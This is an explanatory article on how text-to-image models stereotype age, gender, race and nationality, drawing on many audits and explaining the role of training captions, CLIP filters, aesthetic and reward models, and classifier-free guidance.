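Image models draw men as young by default too. Proteus drew only 3 percent women, yet 92 percent of its faces were under 40. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the average age was 26.5 for Gemini, which drew mostly women, and 31.7 for GPT, which drew mostly men. This gap may reflect a difference between the two models rather than between women and men, because Gemini's youngest faces came from "a human being", the prompt for which it drew the most men.

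A University of Toronto study gives more direct evidence about women. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, a team led by Delaney Thibodeau used Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion to create 120 pictures with the prompts "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and the same for "a male". None of the women was over 40, none of the men was bald, and nobody had a visible physical disability. The sample is small, but the absence of older women would be surprising if the generators drew adults of all ages.

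In Wei's study, adding "angry" to the prompt raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 percent. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness all increased the share of men, whereas happiness had the least effect on who appeared. Both tendencies make it harder for a user to get a middle-aged woman in an ordinary mood.

### Young Black women

Youth and womanhood are each common in generated portraits, but young Black women are rare. Wei's team estimated how often they would appear if a generator drew people in proportion to the world's population. They multiplied the shares of people who are under 40, female and Black:

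0.627 × 0.497 × 0.169 ≈ 0.053

That gives an expected rate of 5.3 percent. The eight models averaged 1.3 percent, a quarter of that. Four models produced none in 1,000 portraits. Wan2.1 was the exception at 6.4 percent, and without it the average falls to 0.6 percent.

The calculation is rough because it assigns most countries to a single racial group and treats age and race as unrelated. Sub-Saharan Africa's population is younger than the world average, so the true share of young Black women is probably higher than 5.3 percent, which would make the shortfall larger.

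Some of the models drew hardly any Black people, and a count by race would have exposed that problem. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, separate counts of women and of Black people would not have revealed the shortage of young Black women. Of its 1,000 portraits, 97.4 percent showed people under 40, 17.2 percent showed women and 13.9 percent showed Black people. If those features had combined at random, about 23 portraits would have shown a young Black woman. Only six did, because most of the Black people it drew were men.

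### Makeup, hair, skin and build

In the Toronto pictures, the women were thin and both sexes were mostly white. More than 90 percent of the images showed neat, shiny hair, unblemished skin and symmetrical features. University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body* describes a set of 300 pictures that also included athletes. In that set, women were more likely than men to be young, blond and conventionally attractive, and to wear revealing clothes such as bathing suits. Men were more often shirtless, hairy and extremely muscular. Men's bodies are therefore idealised too, but as large and strong.

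*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that the women in its pictures frequently wore blush and contouring, while the men seldom seemed to wear any makeup. This observation comes from looking through the pictures, and the paper gives no count. The makeup was heavy enough that it may have affected the study's measurements of skin colour.

Doh and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium, using 26,400 faces. Their prompts followed the pattern "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]", with attributes such as "attractive", "unattractive", "happy" and "unhappy". They also left the attribute out, to see what each model drew by default. They then turned the cropped faces into embeddings and calculated a score for each group:

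*L* = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

If the faces of women drawn from prompts with no attribute lie 10 units from the "unattractive" faces and 8 from the "attractive" ones, *L* is 2. A positive score means the default face is closer to the "attractive" faces than to the "unattractive" ones.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the default faces of both sexes were generally closer to "unattractive". In version 3.5, only women's faces had moved to the "attractive" side. These scores came from CLIP. A related measure, using embeddings from a face-recognition model, also placed white and Black men slightly towards "attractive", but women had moved several times further. The method has the advantage of not depending on anybody's opinion of the faces, but "attractive" here means whatever Stable Diffusion draws for that word, and no human judges checked whether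 they agreed.

Version 3.5 also drew younger people than version 2.1, and its women varied less in whether they wore makeup. Makeup had become so closely tied to a woman's ordinary appearance that its absence was part of how the model depicted unhappiness. Version 2.1 conveyed "unhappy" mainly through frowns and downturned mouths, while in version 3.5, unhappy women also looked older and less groomed, and wore no makeup.

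Doh's team suspects that stricter selection of training pictures helped to narrow the range, but the experiment could not test this.

Describing a person's features in the prompt does not necessarily produce a wider range of people. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues generated 5,984 images from almost 1,500 descriptions of men, women and non-binary people, some flattering and some not. Sixty women and non-binary people, all regular users of social media in the UK, rated 1,200 of the images. They placed 74 percent in the younger age groups and judged that 86.5 percent showed lighter skin. These figures cover all genders and come from prompts that described people's looks, so they do not measure how a woman looks by default. The raters also found the images more sexualised when the prompt included unflattering details such as "a wide nose", whatever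 the person's gender.

Weinmann and colleagues noticed that Midjourney's portraits were the most varied of the three platforms they studied and the only ones to include people outside current beauty standards. They did not measure this, but they recommend that others do.

### Smiles, tilted heads and smaller faces

A woman's pose and framing in a picture can also carry assumptions. Weinmann's team collected 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" and measured three features that psychologists have linked to lower status or dominance.

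The first was facial prominence, the share of the picture that the face takes up. It averaged 13 percent for men and 10 percent for women, whose portraits showed more of the body. Earlier research found that when the face is less prominent, viewers pay less attention to the person's mind and more to the body. The difference appeared in images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney but not in those from Stable Diffusion XL.

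Everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits and nearly everyone did in Stable Diffusion XL's, but Midjourney produced only two smiles in 256 pictures. The researchers had planned to count smiles, which would have shown almost no difference between the sexes. They measured the curve of the lips instead, and women's smiles were stronger on both platforms where people smiled. The average angle was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men.

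Women also tilted their heads further to the side, an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men. Most of that gap came from DALL·E 3. It was small in Stable Diffusion XL and not statistically significant in Midjourney.

A two-degree tilt can't be recognized as a bias in any one portrait, and many real women smile broadly for photographers. The study shows that these habits carry over to generated portraits, but it did not compare them with a matched set of real ones, so it can't show whether the generators exaggerate the habits or copy them.

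### More pictures of women

A generator that draws more women is not necessarily fairer to them. In Wei's study of eight models, SANA had the highest share of portraits showing women, at 95 percent. But more than 60 percent of its portraits showed white girls and young women aged 10 to 19, and none showed a Black person. Proteus drew almost no women, but replacing it with SANA would not improve the representation of older women or Black women.

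The prompt also affects which gender appears. Stable Diffusion XL drew women for "a person" and only men for "a competent person". A developer who checked only the first prompt might conclude that the model favoured women. Adding women to pictures of baking and baby care would also raise the total number of women without changing the pictures of construction sites and surgeries.

Equal numbers are still worth having in those places. If a model never draws a female general practitioner, improving the way it draws women won't fix that. But equal numbers don't show whether any of the women are old, heavy, plain or serious, and the pictures would be equal only if men and women appeared in comparable variety.

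Efforts to increase the number of women can also conflict with efforts to improve how they are portrayed. While preparing DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent training pictures and relied more on narrow ones. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw them. OpenAI also found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from innocent prompts such as "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". The company does not say whether the readmitted pictures contributed. It added a step that steers the model away from suggestive pictures, and the rate fell to 0.7 percent on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI says the released model still favoured conventional beauty.

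## What do generators assume about people and places in other countries?

When a prompt names a country, image generators often put its people in traditional dress. They also tend to repeat the same few kinds of house and street, and to consistently make some countries look poorer than others. The language a prompt is written in can have a similar effect, even if the prompt names a different country.

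### 206 nationalities, five activities

Ghosh and colleagues compared 13 countries with three richer ones, which left out most of the world. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested two generators, DALL·E 3 and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 206 nationalities. Each generator made one picture per nationality for each of five activities, for a total of 2,060 pictures. The activities were cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing football in a park, and working from home on a laptop.

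Alsudais checked the pictures by hand and labeled them "traditional" if people appeared to wear traditional clothes. Clothes from a neighbouring country also counted. The football and jogging pictures could get a second label, "impractical", for clothes unsuited to exercise.

Traditional dress appeared in 585 pictures (28.4 percent). The share was highest for the Middle East and North Africa, at 70.4 percent, followed by South Asia at 65.0 percent. Gemini's pictures of couples cooking showed traditional dress for 19 of the 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Low-income countries also had a high share, at 53.3 percent, but traditional dress was more closely linked to a country's region than to its income.

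Of the 824 sports pictures, 15.9 percent showed impractical clothes. Gemini, the newer model, showed traditional dress less often than DALL·E 3 (25.7 percent compared with 31.1) but impractical clothes more often (18.2 percent compared with 13.6), so it was not clearly better.

One picture per prompt is weak evidence about any single country, though the regional totals rest on many more. Alsudais repeated the football prompt for one country, with five pictures from each generator, and nine of the ten were both traditional and impractical. That case had already received both labels, so the repeat doesn't show that the other results would repeat as well.

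### When is national dress an error?

Traditional dress is sometimes right, so the 28.4 percent is not an error rate. Suppose the prompts "an Indian woman at her wedding" and "an Indian woman playing tennis" both produce a woman in a red sari. The wedding picture is plausible, because many Indian brides wear one. A hundred such pictures would still be misleading, since Indian brides also wear other colours and clothes. Even one picture of a tennis player in a sari is an error, because hardly anyone competes in one. A headscarf on a tennis player would be plausible, since some women play sports in one.

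A single picture is enough to show an error when the clothes make no sense for the activity. Plausible clothes are an error only if people in the generated pictures wear them much more often than real people do in the same situation.

Alsudais's "impractical" label comes close to the tennis case, but it also covers business suits, which are not national dress. The "traditional" label is harder to interpret because many Saudi men wear the thobe, a long robe, in everyday life, so a thobe in a coffee shop is normal. The study had no real photographs showing how often people in each country dress this way.

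Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, did use real photographs. They generated more than 19,000 pictures of 576 activities, including weddings, greetings and games, in 16 countries with six models. A language model listed stereotypical features for each country, and software scored how strongly each feature appeared in a picture. The team then subtracted the average score for real photographs:

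excess = score in the generated picture − average score in real photographs

If a picture scores 0.40 for a feature and the photographs average 0.25, the excess is 0.15. Each picture's exaggeration score is its largest excess, or zero if no feature exceeds the average.

All six models exaggerated more for the countries of the Global South than for the United States and four Western European countries. The measured gaps were small, between 0.01 and 0.04, but they may understate the true ones. The team found real photographs through Google to use as a baseline, and used CLIP to choose the five that best matched each prompt. If CLIP scores stereotypical pictures higher, the baseline was already exaggerated.

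The study also shows why a single correct picture is hard to define. A family eating at home in Iran might sit at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, a cloth spread for the meal.

### Scores and rewritten prompts

Developers and researchers often use software to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Alsudais tested three such systems: CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model that can also analyze pictures. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although none of the prompts specified it. With scores multiplied by 100, the averages with and without traditional dress were 33.5 and 32.8 for CLIP, 26.6 and 24.7 for ALIGN, and 80.0 and 74.4 for GPT-4.1 mini.

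Alsudais then removed the country from the text and scored the same pictures again. ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini now gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional dress, while CLIP still scored those with it slightly higher. This suggests that traditional dress had scored higher in two of the systems because the text named the country. However, the two groups of pictures came largely from different countries, and some country names may produce higher scores whatever people are wearing. Comparing two pictures of people from the same country would have avoided this problem.

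"Elephant ant man" is an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Malakouti and colleagues found that a CLIP-based score rated a picture with actual elephants above a more accurate one.

OpenAI's system also rewrites prompts before DALL·E 3 generates images from them, and Alsudais collected the rewritten prompts. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3 percent of those for images showing traditional dress and 16.6 percent of the others. The rewritten prompt for a Saudi couple cooking included both traditional attire and a traditional dish.

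Traditional dress and the word "traditional", from Alsudais:

| Activity | Pictures with traditional dress, both generators | Rewritten prompts with "traditional", DALL·E 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Drinking coffee | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Working from home | 12.1% | 1.0% |

The table shows why the gap between 50.3 and 16.6 percent doesn't prove that the word causes traditional dress. Cooking had the most traditional dress and by far the most uses of the word, some of which described food, so combining all five activities would produce a gap even if the word had no effect on clothing. Traditional dress was also fairly common in the football pictures, where the word was rare. A later audit, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), tested causation directly and found that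 rewriting prompts makes pictures more stereotypical.

### Houses, roads and stoves

Naming a country in a prompt also changes the buildings and streets in the generated images. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) generated 160,000 pictures of ten subjects, such as a house, a car and a stove, in 16 countries, using three versions of Stable Diffusion and another open model, FLUX.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered questions about each picture, such as what the house was made of. In a test sample, its answers matched human judges' answers 86 percent of the time.

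Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted 99 percent of Egyptian houses as stone and 88 percent of British houses as brick. Across the four models, 77 percent of the cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road behind them, while 85 percent of those in the United States had a paved road.

Like the wedding sari, these figures need to be compared with what is common in each country. Brick is common in Britain, so 88 percent may be close to the real share. Stone is much harder to defend for Egypt, where many modern homes are concrete and brick. Nigeria has many unpaved roads, but the study doesn't measure how often Nigerians drive on them.

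Gemini also rated how wealthy each scene looked, from 1 for impoverished to 5 for luxurious. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The gap was less apparent in FLUX.1, which made nearly everything look polished.

To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used a score that runs from 0, when every picture gives the same answer, to 1, when all the possible answers are equally common:

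diversity = (e^*H* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the entropy, which grows as the answers become more evenly spread. With two possible answers, a 50–50 split scores 1, an 85–15 split scores about 0.53, and a 99–1 split scores about 0.06.

The generated images averaged 0.44 for variety in their main subject, compared with 0.60 for a collection of real photographs from around the world. The newer models produced less varied images overall than Stable Diffusion 2.1. The four countries with the least varied images were Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and India, so rich countries were affected too. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used a different measure and found real photographs 2.7 times as varied as generated ones.

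Some household objects had also moved outdoors.

Share of pictures set outdoors, from Basu and colleagues:

| Object | Real photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 12% | 99% | 88% | 16% |
| Cooking pot | 4% | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Stove | 7% | 84% | 42% | 12% |

One possible reason is that every prompt ended with "in" and a country, and a street or landscape indicates the country more clearly than a kitchen wall does. The study did not run the prompts without the country, so it can't confirm this.

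In 2023, the news site Rest of World found similar patterns in Midjourney when it generated 100 pictures for each combination of six countries and five subjects. According to an extract published by Longreads, 99 of the 100 pictures of "a Mexican person" included a sombrero or similar hat, and at least two of "an Indian person" appeared to show Native American-style feathered headdresses. Most pictures of "an American person" showed light-skinned women in front of the American flag, so Midjourney added a national symbol for a rich country too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults* reports that most of the pictures of New Delhi's streets showed pollution and litter, and that Indonesian food appeared almost exclusively on banana leaves.

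### Suburban families and American smiles

There is much less evidence on family scenes. The media scholar Roland Meyer told Science News Explores that DALL·E tends to produce "a strange kind of 1950s middle-class suburbia". This is one researcher's impression, although it fits the North American kitchens and backyards that Bianchi and colleagues counted in Stable Diffusion's images. Kalluri said that none of the generated families in her research seemed to have two mothers or two fathers.

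The broad "American" smile is another common complaint. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) gives isolated examples of generated people breaking local customs, including Russians smiling at the camera and Japanese people hugging. *Imagining the Far East* (2025), an interview study of how East Asian women see generated pictures of themselves, recorded the complaint "big smile" 14 times. One participant said the model always produced a very exaggerated smile, and that showing so many teeth was not common or ideal for East Asian women.

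People smile at different rates in different countries. *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* (2019) found smiles in 5.6 percent of video frames of Americans and 1.5 percent of frames of people in China. However, the participants were reacting to advertisements, and people may behave differently when posing for a photograph.

Researchers do not appear to have counted smiles in generated pictures country by country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) counted them by gender and found that 74.5 percent of women and 33.3 percent of men smiled in pictures from the generator Ideogram. Weinmann's team found that smiling also depends heavily on the model. Some of DALL·E 3's smiles may come from rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompt for the Saudi couple included "fond smiles", and words such as "joy" and "laughter" were common in the others that Alsudais collected.

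### The same prompt in another language

A prompt's language can change the picture even when its meaning stays the same. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) call it "Surface-over-Semantics" when a model follows the prompt's language and script more closely than its meaning. They wrote prompts such as "A photo of a German person" for 171 cultural identities, had native speakers translate them from English into 13 other languages, and ran them on seven models.

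Their score compares each picture's embedding with two averages. One is the average of all pictures of the identity in the prompt, whatever the language. The other is the average of all pictures from prompts in that language, whatever the identity:

SoS = cos(*identity average*, *picture*) − cos(*language average*, *picture*)

Suppose a Finnish prompt asks for a German person. If the picture's similarity is 0.60 to the average for Germans and 0.68 to the average for Finnish prompts, the score is −0.08. A negative score means that the prompt's language influenced the picture more than the requested nationality did.

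Six of the seven models had negative average scores, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. Each of these six also showed a "strong" pull towards the language in at least two languages. The study defines "strong" as a score in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would qualify even if the effect were weak everywhere.

One version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures from prompts written in Finnish, although every prompt asked for a person and very few asked for a Finn. With Hindi prompts, saris appeared in the descriptions of more than 16 percent of the pictures from AltDiffusion, a multilingual model. Only a handful of the 171 identities in the prompts are groups whose women commonly wear saris, and a third of the prompts asked for a man. A smaller test with houses gave similar results.

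Part of the effect probably arises because models process some languages poorly. AltDiffusion's images mostly followed the meaning of prompts, but the prompt's language influenced them more when it was Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which the developers had not trained the model on. Another model, Kandinsky 3, often responded to prompts in Hindi, Arabic and several other languages with butterflies and dreamlike scenes, which look more like failures to interpret the prompt than cultural assumptions.

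Holtermann and colleagues do not consider every effect of language a mistake. Someone who asks in Finnish for "the house of the president" may well mean Finland's president, while a medieval knight should look the same whatever the language of the prompt. A Finnish prompt for a German person is less ambiguous because it names the nationality.

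## Why does an image model exaggerate what is typical?

Every stage between a web photograph and a generated picture can add exaggeration, including the choice of photographs, their captions, the filters, the text encoder, and the tuning that makes results more pleasing. A setting called guidance then strengthens whatever distinguishes the prompt from other prompts. In some products, rewriting the prompt adds to the effect. Researchers have measured exaggeration at most of these stages for gender, at fewer for race, and at hardly any for Indigenous dress.

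### Photographs and captions

The best-documented training data come from LAION, a non-profit that collected links to web pictures and the short descriptions websites attach to them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION's collections. Developers now disclose much less, so most of the evidence concerns older models.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find and classify about 200 million people in one of these collections. The software classified about 42 percent as male and 35 percent as female. It classified about 28 percent as white, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and could not assign a race to more than half. The seven racial categories did not include Indigenous people, so the study doesn't show how often Native Americans appear.

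The team then checked whether the data predicted the models' output. For more than 2,000 roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they compared the share of women in LAION's pictures with the share in pictures from two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight line fitted to the results explained about 64 percent of the variation between roles. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures showed people who weren't white in these roles.

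The number of photographs can't explain every default. Men outnumber women in LAION-400M, yet Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women for "a person".

Captions matter too, because a model learns what "Native American" looks like mainly from pictures whose captions use those words. Captions show markedness, since people tend to mention what they find unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30 percent of the male ones. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) suggests that captions often leave whiteness unmentioned for a similar reason.

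The same habit could explain the feathers in images of Native Americans. A photograph of a Native American accountant might be captioned "accountant at her desk", while the caption for a dancer in ceremonial dress is more likely to mention the dancer's people. A model trained on such captions would then associate the group's name with ceremonial dress. This is plausible, but researchers do not appear to have counted how often captions identify Native Americans in everyday clothes.

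### What the filters keep

Many web captions describe their pictures badly, so the people who build training sets discard most of what they collect. They often use CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and keep only the pairs above a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30 percent.

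They examined about 11,000 of the pictures in which face-recognition software had found exactly one face. There were 42 percent more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64 percent more afterwards. Older women passed less often than men of the same age, while the youngest girls passed more often than boys. Captions in English passed 48 percent of the time, and those in non-Western languages generally passed less often. Faces that CLIP grouped with Black people passed most often, and those it grouped with Asian people passed least often.

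The filter also favoured some familiar pairings. Captions containing "queen" passed more often if they mentioned women, and captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men. A CLIP filter could discard an accurate caption because the picture does not match what CLIP associates with the words. It might remove a picture of a Native American accountant even if the caption did identify her, but Hong and colleagues did not test this case.

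A second kind of filter selects pictures that look good. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores each picture from 1 to 10, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures it had selected. Taylor and colleagues found that pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than expected to score at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

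The team also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. No Native American, African or Oceanian work reached 6.5. The predictor gives higher scores to realistic paintings, prints and photographs than to pictures of objects, and much of the museum's non-Western art consists of objects. A preference for Western culture doesn't fully explain the scores, because Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department.

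The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. Most of its training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, and the rest were scored by 294 AI enthusiasts in one dataset and 18 in another. LAION's founder chose how to combine the three sources based partly on his own taste.

There is less evidence about safety filters, though OpenAI reported that its own filter had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Hong's team studied only pictures that had passed a safety filter, so their results do not show who was in the pictures that filter removed.

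### From words to looks

In *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested whether gender bias was already present in the prompt's embedding, before the model draws anything. They wrote sets of three prompts that differed only in words such as "person", "woman" and "man". For each set, they compared the prompts' embeddings, the model's internal state after the last denoising step, and the finished pictures.

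At all three stages, the neutral version was closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one. This held for three versions of Stable Diffusion with two different text encoders. Gender also affected objects that the prompts had not mentioned, but not the ones they had. For example, a prompt about someone playing music could produce different instruments for a man and a woman.

The study shows that the pattern exists before the model starts drawing, but not how much of the final bias the text encoder causes. The rest of the model also learned from captioned pictures and could have acquired the same associations. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the names of peoples or countries, so their results don't show that the embedding of "Native American" already encodes an association with feathers.

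### Tuning on what people prefer

After the main training, many developers tune their models on human preferences. People compare pictures and choose the ones they like, and a separate system called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher scores from the reward model.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people confuse a good picture with a good-looking person. They told 47 participants that every face in the study was AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants ranked the faces and later rated their attractiveness. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect was smaller, but still present, when they judged image quality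 rather than aesthetic appeal.

The reward models showed the same preference. The team edited photographs of faces to vary 40 features separately, such as hair colour, makeup and attractiveness. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five reward models. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one of these four made the faces it drew more attractive, younger and more often female. Several audits likewise found that the default woman is young and conventionally pretty.

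A reward model can override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces that averaged 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. When researchers adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward model's score, the average rose to 0.87.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to study race. They started with noise that produced people of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the score. Among the people who did not look white at first, 89 percent looked white after the adjustment when the reward model was HPS, and 76 percent did when it was ImageReward. CLIP classified the faces, so its biases may have affected these figures.

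The reward models also scored pictures of workers higher when the worker's gender matched the majority in that job in the United States. They therefore rewarded what was typical as well as what was attractive. The effects differ between reward models, though. ImageReward turned more than 39 percent of the women into men, whereas Mannering's tuning with another reward model produced more women.

Mannering and colleagues note that most text-to-image models on one popular leaderboard for open models have undergone some kind of preference tuning. But developers use different reward models and methods, so these experiments can't show how much tuning has changed a particular product. The experiments also dealt with faces and bodies, not national dress or houses.

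### How guidance works

Guidance makes a picture fit the prompt more closely, usually at the cost of variety. To use the standard version, developers remove the captions from some training pictures, so that the model learns to work both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the model makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

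guided prediction = empty + *w* × (prompted − empty)

If one number in the prediction is 2 with the empty prompt and 3 with the user's prompt, then *w* = 1 gives 3 and *w* = 5 gives 7, which is more than the prompt alone would produce.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the idealised formula for what guidance is meant to do:

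chance of drawing *x* ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*c*|*x*)^*w*

Here *x* is a picture and *c* is the caption used as a prompt. The first term is how common the picture is, and the second is how likely a picture like it is to have that caption. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". At *w* = 1, the formula gives the same mix of pictures as the training data has for that caption. Raising *w* favours pictures that are especially likely to have the caption.

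As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1 percent of all pictures of people show feathers. Half of the pictures with feathers have the caption "Native American", and so do 0.5 percent of the pictures without feathers.

| | Feathers | No feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pictures, *p*(*x*) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chance of the caption, *p*(*c*\|*x*) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Weight at *w* = 1 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495 |
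| Weight at *w* = 2 | 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 | 0.99 × 0.005² = 0.00002475 |
| Share of results at *w* = 1 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share of results at *w* = 2 | about 99% | about 1% |

Half of the training pictures with this caption show no feathers, but at *w* = 2 almost every generated image has them. That is a modest setting compared with the 5 that Mannering's team used to generate faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

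Real generators only approximate the formula. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses earlier work showing that guided generation doesn't draw from this idealised distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution for a simplified model and identifies two effects. Guidance magnifies the features that set a group of pictures apart, so it can push those features beyond what was in the training data. It also concentrates the results around a single picture, the one the model would produce if it started from zero noise. The team found both effects in large image generators, although the concentration was limited.

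Some current generators, such as the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025, are autoregressive rather than diffusion models. However, Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers have added similar guidance terms to non-diffusion models.

### Distinctive or merely common

The formula helps separate two ways a picture can become too typical. One is that the name of a group brings in the features that most distinguish it from everyone else, even if most of its members don't have them. Feathers are rare in pictures of people, but pictures that show them are far more likely than other pictures to have the caption "Native American".

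An unmarked word such as "woman" works differently. Suppose 80 percent of the pictures of women show someone under 40, and captions use the word "woman" for 30 percent of the pictures in each age group. The second term in the formula is then the same for both groups, so 80 percent of the results show a woman under 40 whatever the value of *w*. The model defaults to the most common look, or to the one that preference tuning has made more likely.

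The two mechanisms can also combine. If captions use "woman" for only 20 percent of the older women, because many use "grandmother" instead, the share of young women rises to 86 percent at *w* = 1 and 90 percent at *w* = 2. The word "woman" contrasts with "man", so guidance may also strengthen features that distinguish women from men in photographs, such as long hair and makeup.

Human stereotypes may form in a similar way. In *Stereotypes* (2016), the economists Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that people overestimate how common a feature is in a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. For example, only a minority of Irish people have red hair, but it is much rarer elsewhere, so it readily comes to mind when people think of the Irish.

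*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the guidance formula in a form that makes the resemblance clear:

chance of drawing *x* ∝ *p*(*x*|*c*) × (*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*))^(*w* − 1)

The fraction is how common a picture is under the caption divided by how common it is overall. In the invented example, it is about 50% / 1% = 50 for feathers and about 50% / 99% = 0.5 for no feathers. Raising *w* from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the odds of feathers by about 100.

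The comparison has limits. Bordalo and his co-authors describe how features come to a person's mind, while guidance is a calculation whose strength a developer can adjust. They also assume that a stereotype exaggerates a real difference between groups, but an image model learns from photographs that may already misrepresent the group, as Edward Curtis's staged portraits did.

### Do models amplify bias or reproduce it?

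Early studies concluded that Stable Diffusion amplified bias, but they used different baselines. Bianchi and colleagues compared generated pictures with real-world statistics, while Friedrich and colleagues (2023) compared them with the training data. A model could exaggerate reality simply by copying training pictures that already exaggerate it.

Seshadri and colleagues examined the second comparison for 62 occupations. They measured how much further the share of women was from 50 percent in generated pictures than in training pictures:

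amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures, which is 25 percentage points below an even split, and 10 percent of the engineers the model generated, which is 40 points below. The model therefore amplified the imbalance by 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

But the prompts never mentioned gender, while more than half of the captions did, often because the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10 percent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The average amplification fell as the team made the captions and prompts more alike.

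| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions indicated which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. Much of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. But people rarely write prompts like web captions, so somebody who types "an engineer" still gets women only 10 percent of the time.

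Later results suggest that guidance can itself amplify bias. Kim and colleagues divide a model's total bias into the part present at a reference guidance setting and the part that appears when guidance changes. Suppose the target is 50 percent men, and a model draws 70 percent men without extra guidance and 85 percent with it. Then 20 points of the bias come from the model and 15 from guidance. In tests that included the recent model FLUX.2, the majority group's share grew as guidance increased.

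They also describe replacing the empty prompt with the user's own prompt, given to a weaker version of the model. Guidance then shifts the mix of people less, but the pictures also match the prompt less closely. This supports the idea that exaggeration comes partly from the contrast between the prompt and everything else. Kim's team still consider amplification poorly understood, including why it tends to be stronger for occupations associated with men.

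The close relationship that Girrbach and colleagues found between data and pictures doesn't settle whether image models exaggerate imbalances in their training data. A straight line could fit just as well if the model enlarged every imbalance by the same proportion. Porikli and Porikli's *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) doesn't settle it either. It found that Flux-1 drew men in 98 percent of its pictures of high-income roles, but it compared those pictures with Google image results, not with the model's training data.

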